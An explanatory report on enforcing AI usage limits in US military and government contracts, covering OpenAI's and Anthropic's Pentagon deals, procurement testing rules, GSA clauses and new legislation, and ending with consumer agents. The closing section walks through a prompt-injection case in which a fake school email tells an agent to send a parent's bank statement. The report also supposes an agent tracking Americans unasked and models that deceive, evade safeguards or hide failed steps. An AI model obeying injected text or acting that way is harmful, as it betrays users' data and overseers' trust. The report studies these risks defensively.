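Once a model is running on a classified network, it is hard for the developer to detect breaches of its contract terms and act on them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit" because the company could neither enforce it technically nor see how the military used Claude. OpenAI says its agreement avoids this problem because its models stay on cloud servers where OpenAI runs its own safety software.

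### Ways to hold a customer to a limit

A usage policy applies to every customer who accepts it, and a negotiated clause binds one customer to particular wording, but the developer needs a separate way to detect breaches of either. Anthropic's own monitoring may catch a business that breaks the policy while using the commercial version of Claude, but only people in the government or at an integrator are in a position to notice a breach involving Claude Gov. A negotiated clause could give the developer a right to inspect records, though a military customer may not want to open classified logs.

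Safety settings can respond immediately because software checks the request. Some refusals come from the model's training, so they stay with the model wherever it runs. Others depend on classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a larger one and may block it from certain actions. A classifier must run alongside the main model, so whoever controls the servers can usually change it or switch it off.

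A developer's last resort is to end the contract, but Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, doubts that this is much of a threat. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the use a developer objects to has already happened by the time it does so. The developer may also not be free to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. In his public order, President Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month phase-out. Anthropic had little means of resisting, as it told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

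| Means | Who can notice a breach | Who decides what to do | How soon anything happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer if it can see the use, otherwise only the customer or integrator | The developer can object, but a government customer follows its own reading in the meantime | After the use, if at all |
| Negotiated clause | The same people, unless the contract gives the developer access to records | The parties first, then any court or other body that the contract or the law provides | Often months or years after the use |
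| Safety settings and monitoring | The software, and anyone who can read its alerts | Whoever controls the software | At once if it blocks the request, later if it only records it |
| Termination | Nobody new, because someone must already have found the breach | The developer, if the contract and the government let it leave | After the use, and perhaps after a notice period |

### How the type of contract changes the remedy

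The government often buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The seller's usual terms, including its usage policy, are then the starting point, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* The government can ask for broader rights, but the seller has to agree and may ask for a higher price. An agency that adds Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot to an existing software licence usually accepts the terms of that licence. Part 15 of the FAR gives agencies more freedom to negotiate, but they tend to avoid it for AI because it is slow.

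It is not unusual for a contractor to restrict how the government uses its product, but enforcing the restriction is difficult. Under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers FAR contracts, a contractor that thinks the government has broken the restriction normally has to keep working and make a claim afterwards, usually for money. The government can also order changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience.

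The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists a contractor's main options as requests for a contract adjustment, settlement proposals after a termination, and formal claims. These options suit a company that has lost money because of a delay or a change of plan. A developer that objects to surveillance may have lost no money, and a payment would not undo the surveillance.

An other transaction agreement leaves more for the parties to negotiate. A July 2025 presentation for the Association of Corporate Counsel lists the FAR and the Contract Disputes Act among the laws that do not apply to these agreements. The parties can copy the Act's disputes procedure into their agreement or write their own. In principle, a developer with enough bargaining power could obtain a quicker remedy than the FAR offers, such as a right to suspend service during a dispute. If the developer does not ask for a remedy,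 or the Pentagon refuses, no standard procedure applies by default.

Tillipman complained in March that OpenAI had not said which kind of contract it had signed, so its red lines were impossible to assess. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal as an other transaction agreement, and documents later released to The Intercept include the classified-network terms of 27 February 2026 as an amendment to that deal. The classified agreement is therefore probably one too. OpenAI has not published its procedure for disputes.

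### Claude inside the Maven Smart System

When the military gets a model through an integrator, the developer may have no direct say over its final use. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

According to the court's August decision, it was the Pentagon's platform partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work. If an officer used Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System for something the policy ruled out, Anthropic's most obvious complaint would be against Palantir. Palantir would then have to confront its own customer, which it has little commercial reason to do. Tillipman notes that a developer's agreement with an integrator may give quite different rights from the integrator's agreement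 with the government. The public has seen neither Palantir's contract with Anthropic nor its terms with the Pentagon for Claude.

The reported use of Maven in the Iran campaign shows why enforcement after delivery matters. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets there. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting* relays a similar Wall Street Journal report, which also mentions intelligence assessments.

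Neither report establishes a breach. Anthropic's policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, and a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not autonomous in that sense. But if officers approved long lists in a few seconds each, there would be little difference between proposing targets and deciding on them, and Anthropic would have no way to find out that this was happening.

Anthropic could ask how its model was used, but asking carried a risk. One of Emil Michael's reasons for calling the company a supply-chain risk was that it had asked about one operation. He wrote that Anthropic's contract with the main contractor "clearly permitted" the use. He may have been right, but he did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should not ask such questions.

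Palantir had moved its work to other models by September, according to Michael. The arrangement would create the same difficulty for any developer whose model Palantir uses instead.

### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI has published several clauses of its February agreement. It says they provide "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", Anthropic's included. The first set covers five subjects:

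| Subject | Published wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols | Who sets the requirements and protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law or policy "requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
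| Other high-stakes decisions | The system will not take over those that need a person's approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires a person's approval |
| Intelligence | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Monitoring under some constraint, and data that may not count as private |
| Law enforcement | No domestic policing except as the law permits, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military involvement in it | Anything those laws allow |

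Most of these limits repeat rules that already bind the Pentagon. The weapons clause may prohibit little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

A contract clause that repeats existing law can still be useful. Tillipman points out in her Washington Technology article that OpenAI could not normally sue the government for violating someone else's Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches. If the contract also forbids that conduct, OpenAI can treat it as a breach and threaten to leave. But the published clauses do not give OpenAI the power Anthropic wanted, to forbid uses that are otherwise lawful.

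One possible exception is OpenAI's claim that later changes to the law or to Pentagon policy would not loosen the contract. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that contract law does not usually work this way, whatever the company intended. Tillipman is more cautious and thinks the answer depends on wording that OpenAI has not released.

### The March amendment

After protests from employees and customers, OpenAI published two more clauses on 2 March. The first bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought. OpenAI summarised the change more broadly, leaving out "intentionally" and writing that its tools "will not be used to conduct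 domestic surveillance".

Tillipman objects to the opening phrase because it is ambiguous. It could mean that the ban agrees with existing law, or that the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the second reading fits the rest of the agreement, which defines its limits by laws that the Pentagon interprets and applies.

The clause on purchased data is a good argument against Tillipman's reading. The government can lawfully buy such data, so the clause would have almost no effect if the ban covered only illegal surveillance. Courts usually try to avoid interpreting a contract in a way that makes part of it pointless. But her practical point still holds, because the Pentagon will apply its own interpretation when it decides what the contract allows, and a dispute might take months or years to resolve.

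She also objects to the word "intentionally". The contract's published parts do not define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that information about Americans was a by-product of some other task. Compliance then depends on how officials describe their purpose, and OpenAI may have no independent evidence of it. Including the word is not unreasonable, though, because an analyst who comes across an American by accident has done nothing wrong.

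The promise that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement does not appear in the two clauses OpenAI quoted. It may be elsewhere in the contract, or it may be only an assurance.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI's main defence is that it has technical controls and so does not have to rely on the wording of its terms. It deploys its models only through the cloud, where it runs classifiers that it can update, and it says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It says it will not supply a model with its "guardrails off", and it criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. The court record in Anthropic's case supports that criticism, because Anthropic had stricter wording but no way to see whether the Pentagon followed it.

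Keeping models in the cloud also rules out some uses. OpenAI does not put its models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field such as those aboard a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models on such devices. This argument is strong in the case of a drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon with a reliable connection, such as one that defends a base. A model in the cloud could also choose a target before a weapon is launched, although the contract might forbid that in some cases.

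The company also says that its engineers with security clearances will help the government, with safety researchers "in the loop". These people might notice something that a classifier misses. But in the part of the February amendment that The Intercept described, the engineers' job is to help government staff set up and use the system, with no mention of a power to stop a use. The government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight", where such a power might appear.

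Tillipman accepts that these safeguards may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because they can work in real time. Her main objection is that nobody outside knows what happens if a classifier blocks something lawful. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", while OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety software. She infers the Pentagon's likely answer from a January memorandum in which Hegseth told officials to use models without usage policies that constrain lawful military work. She reads this as covering technical limits as well as written ones.

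She also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the Pentagon would tolerate the safeguards because the models were good. This suggests that the Pentagon may not be obliged to keep them, though a remark at a staff meeting is weak evidence of what the contract requires. The June presidential order has since strengthened her objection, because it directs agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on.

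As Tillipman points out, it is somewhat ironic that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic because it did not want a company to restrict military work, then signed with OpenAI, which claims far more control over its model in daily use. OpenAI's arrangement seems to make breaches easier to detect than Anthropic's does, but to define them less clearly.

### One request under three kinds of term

Suppose an analyst at a US military command is investigating smuggling through a foreign port. The Pentagon has bought a month of location records for 40,000 phones from a data broker. The analyst asks a model to summarise the movements around one warehouse. The summary lists twelve phones that were there at night. Three of them spent the rest of the month in the United States, so they probably belong to Americans. The analyst then asks where the owners of those three phones live and whom they meet.

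The details are invented, but such purchases are legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed this out in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

| Contract term | The summary | The follow-up on three Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban on analysing Americans' location data | Breach, unless someone removes their records first | Breach |
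| Ban on intentional surveillance of Americans | Probably allowed, because the Americans appear by accident | Probably a breach |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed | Allowed if the Pentagon considers it lawful |

The outright ban is the clearest, but it could obstruct a legitimate investigation. Someone would have to analyse the data to work out which phones belong to Americans before removing them. Anthropic's actual limit is narrower than the one in the table. It prohibits *mass* surveillance, so a question about three people would probably be acceptable, while the same question about every phone in a city would not.

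A ban like OpenAI's on intentional surveillance seems to cover the follow-up, because the analyst is now deliberately using purchased data to track particular Americans. The analyst could reply that the purpose is to catch foreign smugglers. Whether that argument works depends on what "domestic surveillance" means.

Under "any lawful use", the follow-up would still have to comply with rules such as Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence work. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually decide whether it did.

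An agent makes intention harder to judge. If the analyst tells an agent to find out who uses the warehouse, the agent might trace the three Americans to their homes without being asked. That would break an outright ban on surveillance of Americans, but it might not break a ban on intentional surveillance, because no person intended it. Anthropic warned of this sort of problem when it said that Claude could collect more about Americans than the user meant.

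None of these terms would stop the model from answering. Claude Gov would at most record a risk score that Anthropic could not read. A classifier in OpenAI's cloud might block the follow-up, but only if it identified the phones as American. It could not easily determine whether a lawyer had approved the request.

Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or adding controls on how staff handle them. To protect the Americans in this example without ending the investigation, software could hide the three American phones until a designated official approved a closer look.

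### The disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's defence depends on the Pentagon accepting a model that refuses some requests. In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document suggesting that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses. The document, a version of the contract labelled P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as designed for national security and having "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document dated 6 February, both sides signed their agreement to an expanded version with the same label.

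OpenAI denied ever accepting this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document seemed to be an earlier draft, and that the company had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account then changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept's reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon investigated. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite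 date. A Pentagon spokesperson also said the phrase was not in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

No corrected version seems to have become public since. The amendment of 27 February contains a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out its text. OpenAI's denial is fairly credible because it is specific and the signed contract could easily disprove it. The lawyer's first confirmation is evidence against the denial, although the lawyer may have relied on the wrong file. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the relevant paragraph.

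Even if the document was a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards", but it could mean something milder. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to rank targets for airstrikes, and a military customer would want fewer such refusals. A model could answer such questions and still refuse to track Americans. The released pages do not list the requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept, so we cannot tell which meaning it intended.

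### Which limits act before a use

Only technical limits can reliably stop a use before it happens without the user's cooperation. They include trained refusals, classifiers that block requests, and keeping a model off certain hardware. Contract claims, termination, and monitoring that only records requests help afterwards, if someone with the right to complain finds out about the use.

Written limits can stop a prohibited use before it happens if the customer takes them seriously. A commander's lawyer might read the contract and advise against the use, and the developer would never hear about it. This probably happens sometimes, but limits that depend on the customer's cooperation protect people least when the customer is determined to ignore them.

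Technical limits need the customer's consent too, at least at the start. The Pentagon tests models before deploying them and can reject one that refuses too much. It also fears hidden limits. Government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. A developer that wants its safeguards to last therefore has to tell the Pentagon about them and get a clause that protects them when they block a lawful request. OpenAI says it has full control over its safeguards, but it has not published a clause that settles what happens when one blocks a lawful request.

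## Can purchasing rules require testing before use?

A buyer has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. It can refuse to pay for a model until the supplier shows how often the model fails, and it can run its own tests before anyone relies on the model's answers. American rules allow the Pentagon to take all these measures but require few of them, and Pentagon leaders have made it easier to skip steps that slow a purchase.

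### One purchase in six phases

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases. Suppose a command wants a language model that reads field reports and lists possible missile launchers for analysts to check. The example and its numbers are imaginary, but they show where the command could catch a bad model and how haste could remove the check:

| Phase | Check that fits there | How a rushed purchase can lose it |
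|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the need | Ask whether a simpler tool, such as a keyword search, would do | The command starts from a product it has already seen |
| 2. Set technical requirements | Require the model to find 95% of the launchers in 1,000 old reports with known answers | The command asks for the latest model and sets no pass mark |
| 3. Invite bids | Make bidders submit test results and known weaknesses | The deadline leaves time for a sales demonstration only |
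| 4. Evaluate and choose | Test each model on reports that no bidder has seen | The command accepts the supplier's own results |
| 5. Manage the contract and delivery | Pay only if the delivered version passes, inspect its logs, require reports of failures, and test every update | Updates go live as soon as they arrive |
| 6. Review | Compare the model's lists with what analysts later found | The command counts users and ignores errors |

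One bidder might claim that its model finds 97% of the launchers, but the model finds only 88% in the command's own test, which includes misspelt and incomplete reports. Because the contract sets a pass mark of 95%, the command can reject the model or make the supplier fix it. Without a pass mark, the command would have to argue about whether 88% is good enough.

The command's pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that listed every vehicle in every report would find all the launchers but be useless.

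Goussac and Boulanin note that the phases often overlap and repeat when the product is software. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continuously through the cloud, so the buyer never receives a finished product for which one test would be enough. A model that passed its test in January may behave differently in March, so the right to test updates is at least as important as the first test.

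### The case for control through purchasing

In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues that governments should use purchasing to influence how companies design military AI. Engineers choose the training data, testing methods and means of human oversight early on, and these choices are difficult and expensive to change later. A government can influence them by stating its requirements before it awards a contract, and it doesn't have to wait for a treaty to do so.

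Allenhöfer would divide the requirements into two groups. The mandatory group would break compliance with the laws of war into criteria that a buyer can verify, and a product that failed would be excluded from the competition. Qualities such as traceability and robustness would earn extra points.

The effect of those points depends on their weight. Suppose supplier A scores 100% on price, speed and performance but 30% on how easily the buyer can audit its model, while supplier B scores 80% and 90%. B wins by 83 points to 79 if auditing counts for 30% of the total, but A wins by 93 to 81 if it counts for 10%. Allenhöfer warns that when buyers look mainly at cost, delivery and technical performance, a company that invests in safeguards is at a disadvantage.

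The Pentagon already uses purchasing criteria to change what suppliers do, but Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models rewards speed. The Pentagon's example supports Allenhöfer's claim that buyers can steer an industry, and also shows that purchasing will make suppliers careful only if the buyer wants them to be.

Goussac and Boulanin want armed forces to publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, so that companies can design for those standards from the start. They also say a government must be able to check suppliers' claims itself or through evaluators it trusts. Such checks are expensive, and opaque models are hard to test in every setting where soldiers might use them, but without checks a government has to rely on the claims of companies that want to make the sale.

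### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while a state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon, so the review should be part of the purchasing process.

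Reviewers need evidence about how a system behaves, and a contract can require the supplier to provide it. Allenhöfer adds that one review is not enough for software that keeps changing. She wants states to write contracts that require the manufacturer to accept a new review after any update that changes the system beyond a certain threshold, and to make any changes the reviewers request. She does not say what that threshold should be.

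The protocol is hard to apply to some language models because, as Goussac and Boulanin point out, it does not define "new" or "weapons, means and methods of warfare". A model that fills in travel forms is clearly not a weapon, means or method of warfare. The imaginary launcher-finder is harder to classify, because it fires nothing itself, but its list could lead to a strike. It is also unclear whether a monthly update makes it new again.

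The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the country. The Pentagon still reviews the legality of its weapons, largely under its own policies. A legal review is also narrower than a performance test, since a system that can be used lawfully may still make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

### Why the Pentagon wants fewer steps

Even people who care about testing have strong reasons to want faster purchasing. Goussac and Boulanin report long-standing agreement that military purchasing is too bureaucratic. Officials designed the process for aircraft and tanks, which have slow-changing requirements and behave predictably in tests. An AI product can be out of date before the paperwork is finished, and companies say the bureaucracy keeps technology firms away from defence work. Delay also reduces safety when soldiers keep using an old model whose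 faults a newer one has corrected.

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board to deal with such delays. The board can waive requirements not set by law, including tests, certifications and the security authorisations that a system needs to run on a military network. The Pentagon must tell Congress about waivers under Directive 3000.09, but this duty does not cover the board's other waivers.

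The board's existence does not prove that testing has stopped, since ChatGPT still had to pass security tests before it joined GenAI.mil in August.

The Pentagon's cuts to weapons testing could do more lasting damage than a waiver, because officials who want a test cannot get one if nobody is available to run it. Goussac and Boulanin list a shortage of skilled workers among the problems armed forces already face when buying AI.

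The type of contract can also remove checks. For the Replicator programme, the Pentagon used a "commercial solutions opening". Under this process, it looks for existing commercial products that meet a need and makes agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Officials can still write tests into such an agreement, but they have to think of it and negotiate the wording.

In 2022 the Pentagon planned standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what to do if a system could not be used in line with the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin say it is still unclear how officials should apply such guidance on a shortened timetable.

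Britain is trying to make the tests faster. In November 2025 its Ministry of Defence launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, a shared platform that measures models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry also prefers to field a basic version early and improve it, because "a 100% solution" may arrive "too late and out of date". In the launcher example, assembling the 1,000 old reports might take months, but the command could then use them to test each new model in a day. The command would have to keep the reports secret, because a supplier that had seen the answers could train its model to pass.

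### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, came close to extending the Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard to civilian agencies. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the agency issued a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026. Anthropic had received notice two days earlier that it was a supply-chain risk.

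GSA's draft *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would have required a supplier to grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for the length of the contract. The licence would have covered "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft would also have barred the model from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's policies. Under those terms, a developer's ban on mass surveillance, or a filter enforcing it, would have had little effect.

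Suppliers objected, and GSA narrowed its demands. Its second draft, published on 17 June, dropped the rule on refusals and limited the licence to the purpose and scope of each contract, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* reports that GSA announced the final version on 28 September and that it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes many differences between the June draft and the final clause but does not list a return of "any lawful" purpose among them. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual regulations that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

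The final clause allows the government to test a model but does not require it to. Agencies may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else they choose, and may stop using the model at any time. A supplier has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model more biased, less accurate or less restrained by its guardrails. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley's later alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

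An agency could comply with this clause without ever testing anything. Notice of a change is useful, but an agent with weaker guardrails could send many emails in seven days.

Another difficulty is that a test with a vague standard gives the buyer power over the supplier without necessarily making the model safer. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she supports checking models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose models give answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also sees some room for such pressure, though much less than in earlier drafts.

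The clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's own policies. But GSA dropped the rule against refusals, so a usage policy that forbids surveillance would seem to still apply unless it conflicts with another part of the clause. Most of the clause is about protecting government data.

### What Congress required in the fiscal 2026 act

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess the AI it uses. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act makes a team under the department's chief digital and AI officer write a standard framework that covers performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. Basumallik and colleagues set out the deadlines:

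| Date | What the Pentagon must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Named leads for specialised areas |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed its major AI systems |

The last deadline falls just over two years after the act became law. A developer that released a new model every four months would release six in that time. The Pentagon could meet the deadline by assessing a system whose model it was about to replace. The assessment's usefulness will depend largely on whether the Pentagon repeats it when the model changes.

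President Trump's June order told agencies to speed up their purchasing by early October 2026, eight months before the framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how officials will coordinate the order with the framework. The rules for faster purchasing may be routine by the time the team finishes its work.

An AI system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used solely for research or testing are exempt. GenAI.mil easily meets that threshold, but a tool that helps 40 people plan cyberattacks would not, even though its mistakes could do far more harm than errors in routine paperwork. The act requires the team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, so the framework could also cover small systems. But Congress has set no deadline for the Pentagon to assess them.

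Congress set no minimum standard for passing the tests, and Basumallik and colleagues criticise the act for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching major milestones, and legislators can then ask what standards it uses.

Section 1513 could affect suppliers more directly. It requires a security framework to guard against insider threats, tampering and data poisoning (when an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from). The Pentagon must then amend its supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, "or take other similar action", to apply the resulting practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. It was due to give Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026.

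That alternative wording matters because several frontier developers seem to have agreements outside the standard purchasing rules, so a change to the supplement might not apply to them. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of any security requirement against how much it would slow AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon under Hegseth to favour speed, and they urge Congress to check its reasoning.

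### A bill on worrying model behaviour

Neither section requires developers to tell the Pentagon when they discover that a model they have already supplied behaves dangerously. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed this requirement on 2 June 2026 in U.S. Senate bill 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

The Pentagon would have to put a reporting clause in its contracts with suppliers of frontier models. A supplier would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, an attempt by a foreign adversary to access one, a compromised supply chain or poisoned data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior" that it had not already disclosed. Such behaviour includes deception, evading safeguards and acting without authorisation. The defence secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

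The bill covers any "other agreement" as well as ordinary contracts, so a company could not avoid the duty by signing an agreement outside the standard rules. Existing contracts would need the clause within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

Developers would learn little from military use, since a company like Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Their reports would mostly rely on findings from their own laboratories and other customers. Those findings could still be valuable to the Pentagon. If a developer found that its model sometimes hid failed steps from civilian users, the Pentagon would want to know before trusting the same model with a target list. The public would probably not see the reports, because the bill provides for protecting classified and commercial information.

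A less noticed part of the bill comes closer to requiring tests before use. It would create a category of high-consequence applications, including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, and cyber operations that affect outside networks. Before the military could use one in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested it realistically, reviewed its legality, documented how it fails and arranged to keep records. The department would normally notify Congress 15 days before the first use, but in extraordinary circumstances it could do so up to 48 hours afterwards.

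### Which rules the buyer can waive

The rules differ in what they ask of a supplier and in who can set them aside:

| Rule | What a supplier must do before use | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark in a contract | Pass the test or go unpaid | The buyer |
| Pentagon testing policy | Cooperate with whatever tests the department runs | The Barrier Removal Board, unless a law requires the test |
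| GSA clause | Provide documents on request and accept assessments if an agency wants them | GSA, by withdrawing the clause |
| Section 1533 | Nothing directly, because the duty falls on the Pentagon | Only Congress can remove the duty, but the Pentagon writes the standards |
| Section 1513 | Follow security practices once they are in its contract | Only Congress can remove the duty, but the Pentagon chooses the practices |
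| Bill 4656 | Report serious problems, and supply a model that the Pentagon can test for high-consequence uses | Nobody yet has to follow it |

A pass mark would have the strongest effect on a supplier that competes on speed. If no company gets paid until its model passes, releasing an unfinished model early brings no head start. In the two-firm example of competing developers, this would remove the extra profit from going first. It would not need inspectors, because the buyer sees every product before paying for it. The rule has to apply to all bidders, or the careful ones will deliver later than the rest.

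However, the buyer in this market is also in a hurry. The official who can require a minimum test score works for a department that rewards fast delivery. That official can drop the requirement if a favoured model fails, and the supplier has no reason to object.

The board cannot waive sections 1533 and 1513, because Congress wrote them into law. But it might still be able to waive a particular test within the framework, because the Pentagon chooses the tests. Neither section forbids the military to use a model that nobody has assessed.

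Gillibrand's bill would forbid the most dangerous uses of AI without prior testing. Officials would keep some discretion, because they would have to complete the tests only "as appropriate to the application". But a named person would have to sign the approval, so investigators would know whom to ask if the system later failed.

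## What developers disclose about models connected to everyday software

People who give an AI agent access to their email account usually can't test the model first, as an armed force can before buying one, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes. Developers now report some tests of their agents, but they choose most of those tests themselves, and the main disclosure laws deal with catastrophes, not with leaked emails or unwanted purchases.

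### Agents that shop and send email

OpenAI announced its Dots agents on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, uses whatever tools its owner connects, and can follow up by text message, email or Slack. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a Dot that, while the app is closed, watches an internet bill, flags a price rise and looks for a better deal.

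Personal users at first needed a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month, to use Dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that American users can approve purchases through a feature called Wallet. A new screen lets people watch, redirect or stop the work. OpenAI said in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it had also enabled Dots by default for Enterprise customers, so some office workers may get an agent they did not ask for.

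Meta launched a rival, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. It can use other apps to send emails and make payments, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) explains that a separate agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some of them may not have used Muse after signing up.

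*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to fund the service by taking a cut of transactions. That gives Meta a reason to make buying easy, although unwanted purchases would soon drive people away.

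Google offers Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and its other office software, and in January 2026 it added an agent to its Chrome browser for paying subscribers in the United States. In a December 2025 security post, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Google said that a second model, which does not see the text of the web pages, would check each action the agent planned, and that the agent would ask the user before completing a purchase or sending a message.

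All three companies rely on a person to approve important steps and on a second model to check the first. But somebody who gets twenty requests a day may start approving them without reading them, and the checking model can misjudge what the user wanted.

### How tools add risk

An agent can act on a mistake before its user notices. When OpenAI introduced Operator, an early browsing agent, in January 2025, it warned that such a system could make mistakes that are "challenging to reverse".

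Permissions also build up. A user might connect a calendar one week, an email account the next and a password manager a month later. Each step is reasonable, but an agent with all three can do things no single permission would allow, such as signing in to a shop and confirming the order from the inbox.

The third problem is that strangers can give an agent instructions. Suppose a parent asks an agent to go through the day's email and pay for a school trip. A stranger posing as the school has sent a message telling the agent to attach the parent's latest bank statement "to complete the payment". The model receives both the parent's request and the stranger's message as text, and may treat both as instructions. If it does, and it can open the statement and send email, the stranger gets the statement. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and OpenAI uses a similar example to explain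 it.

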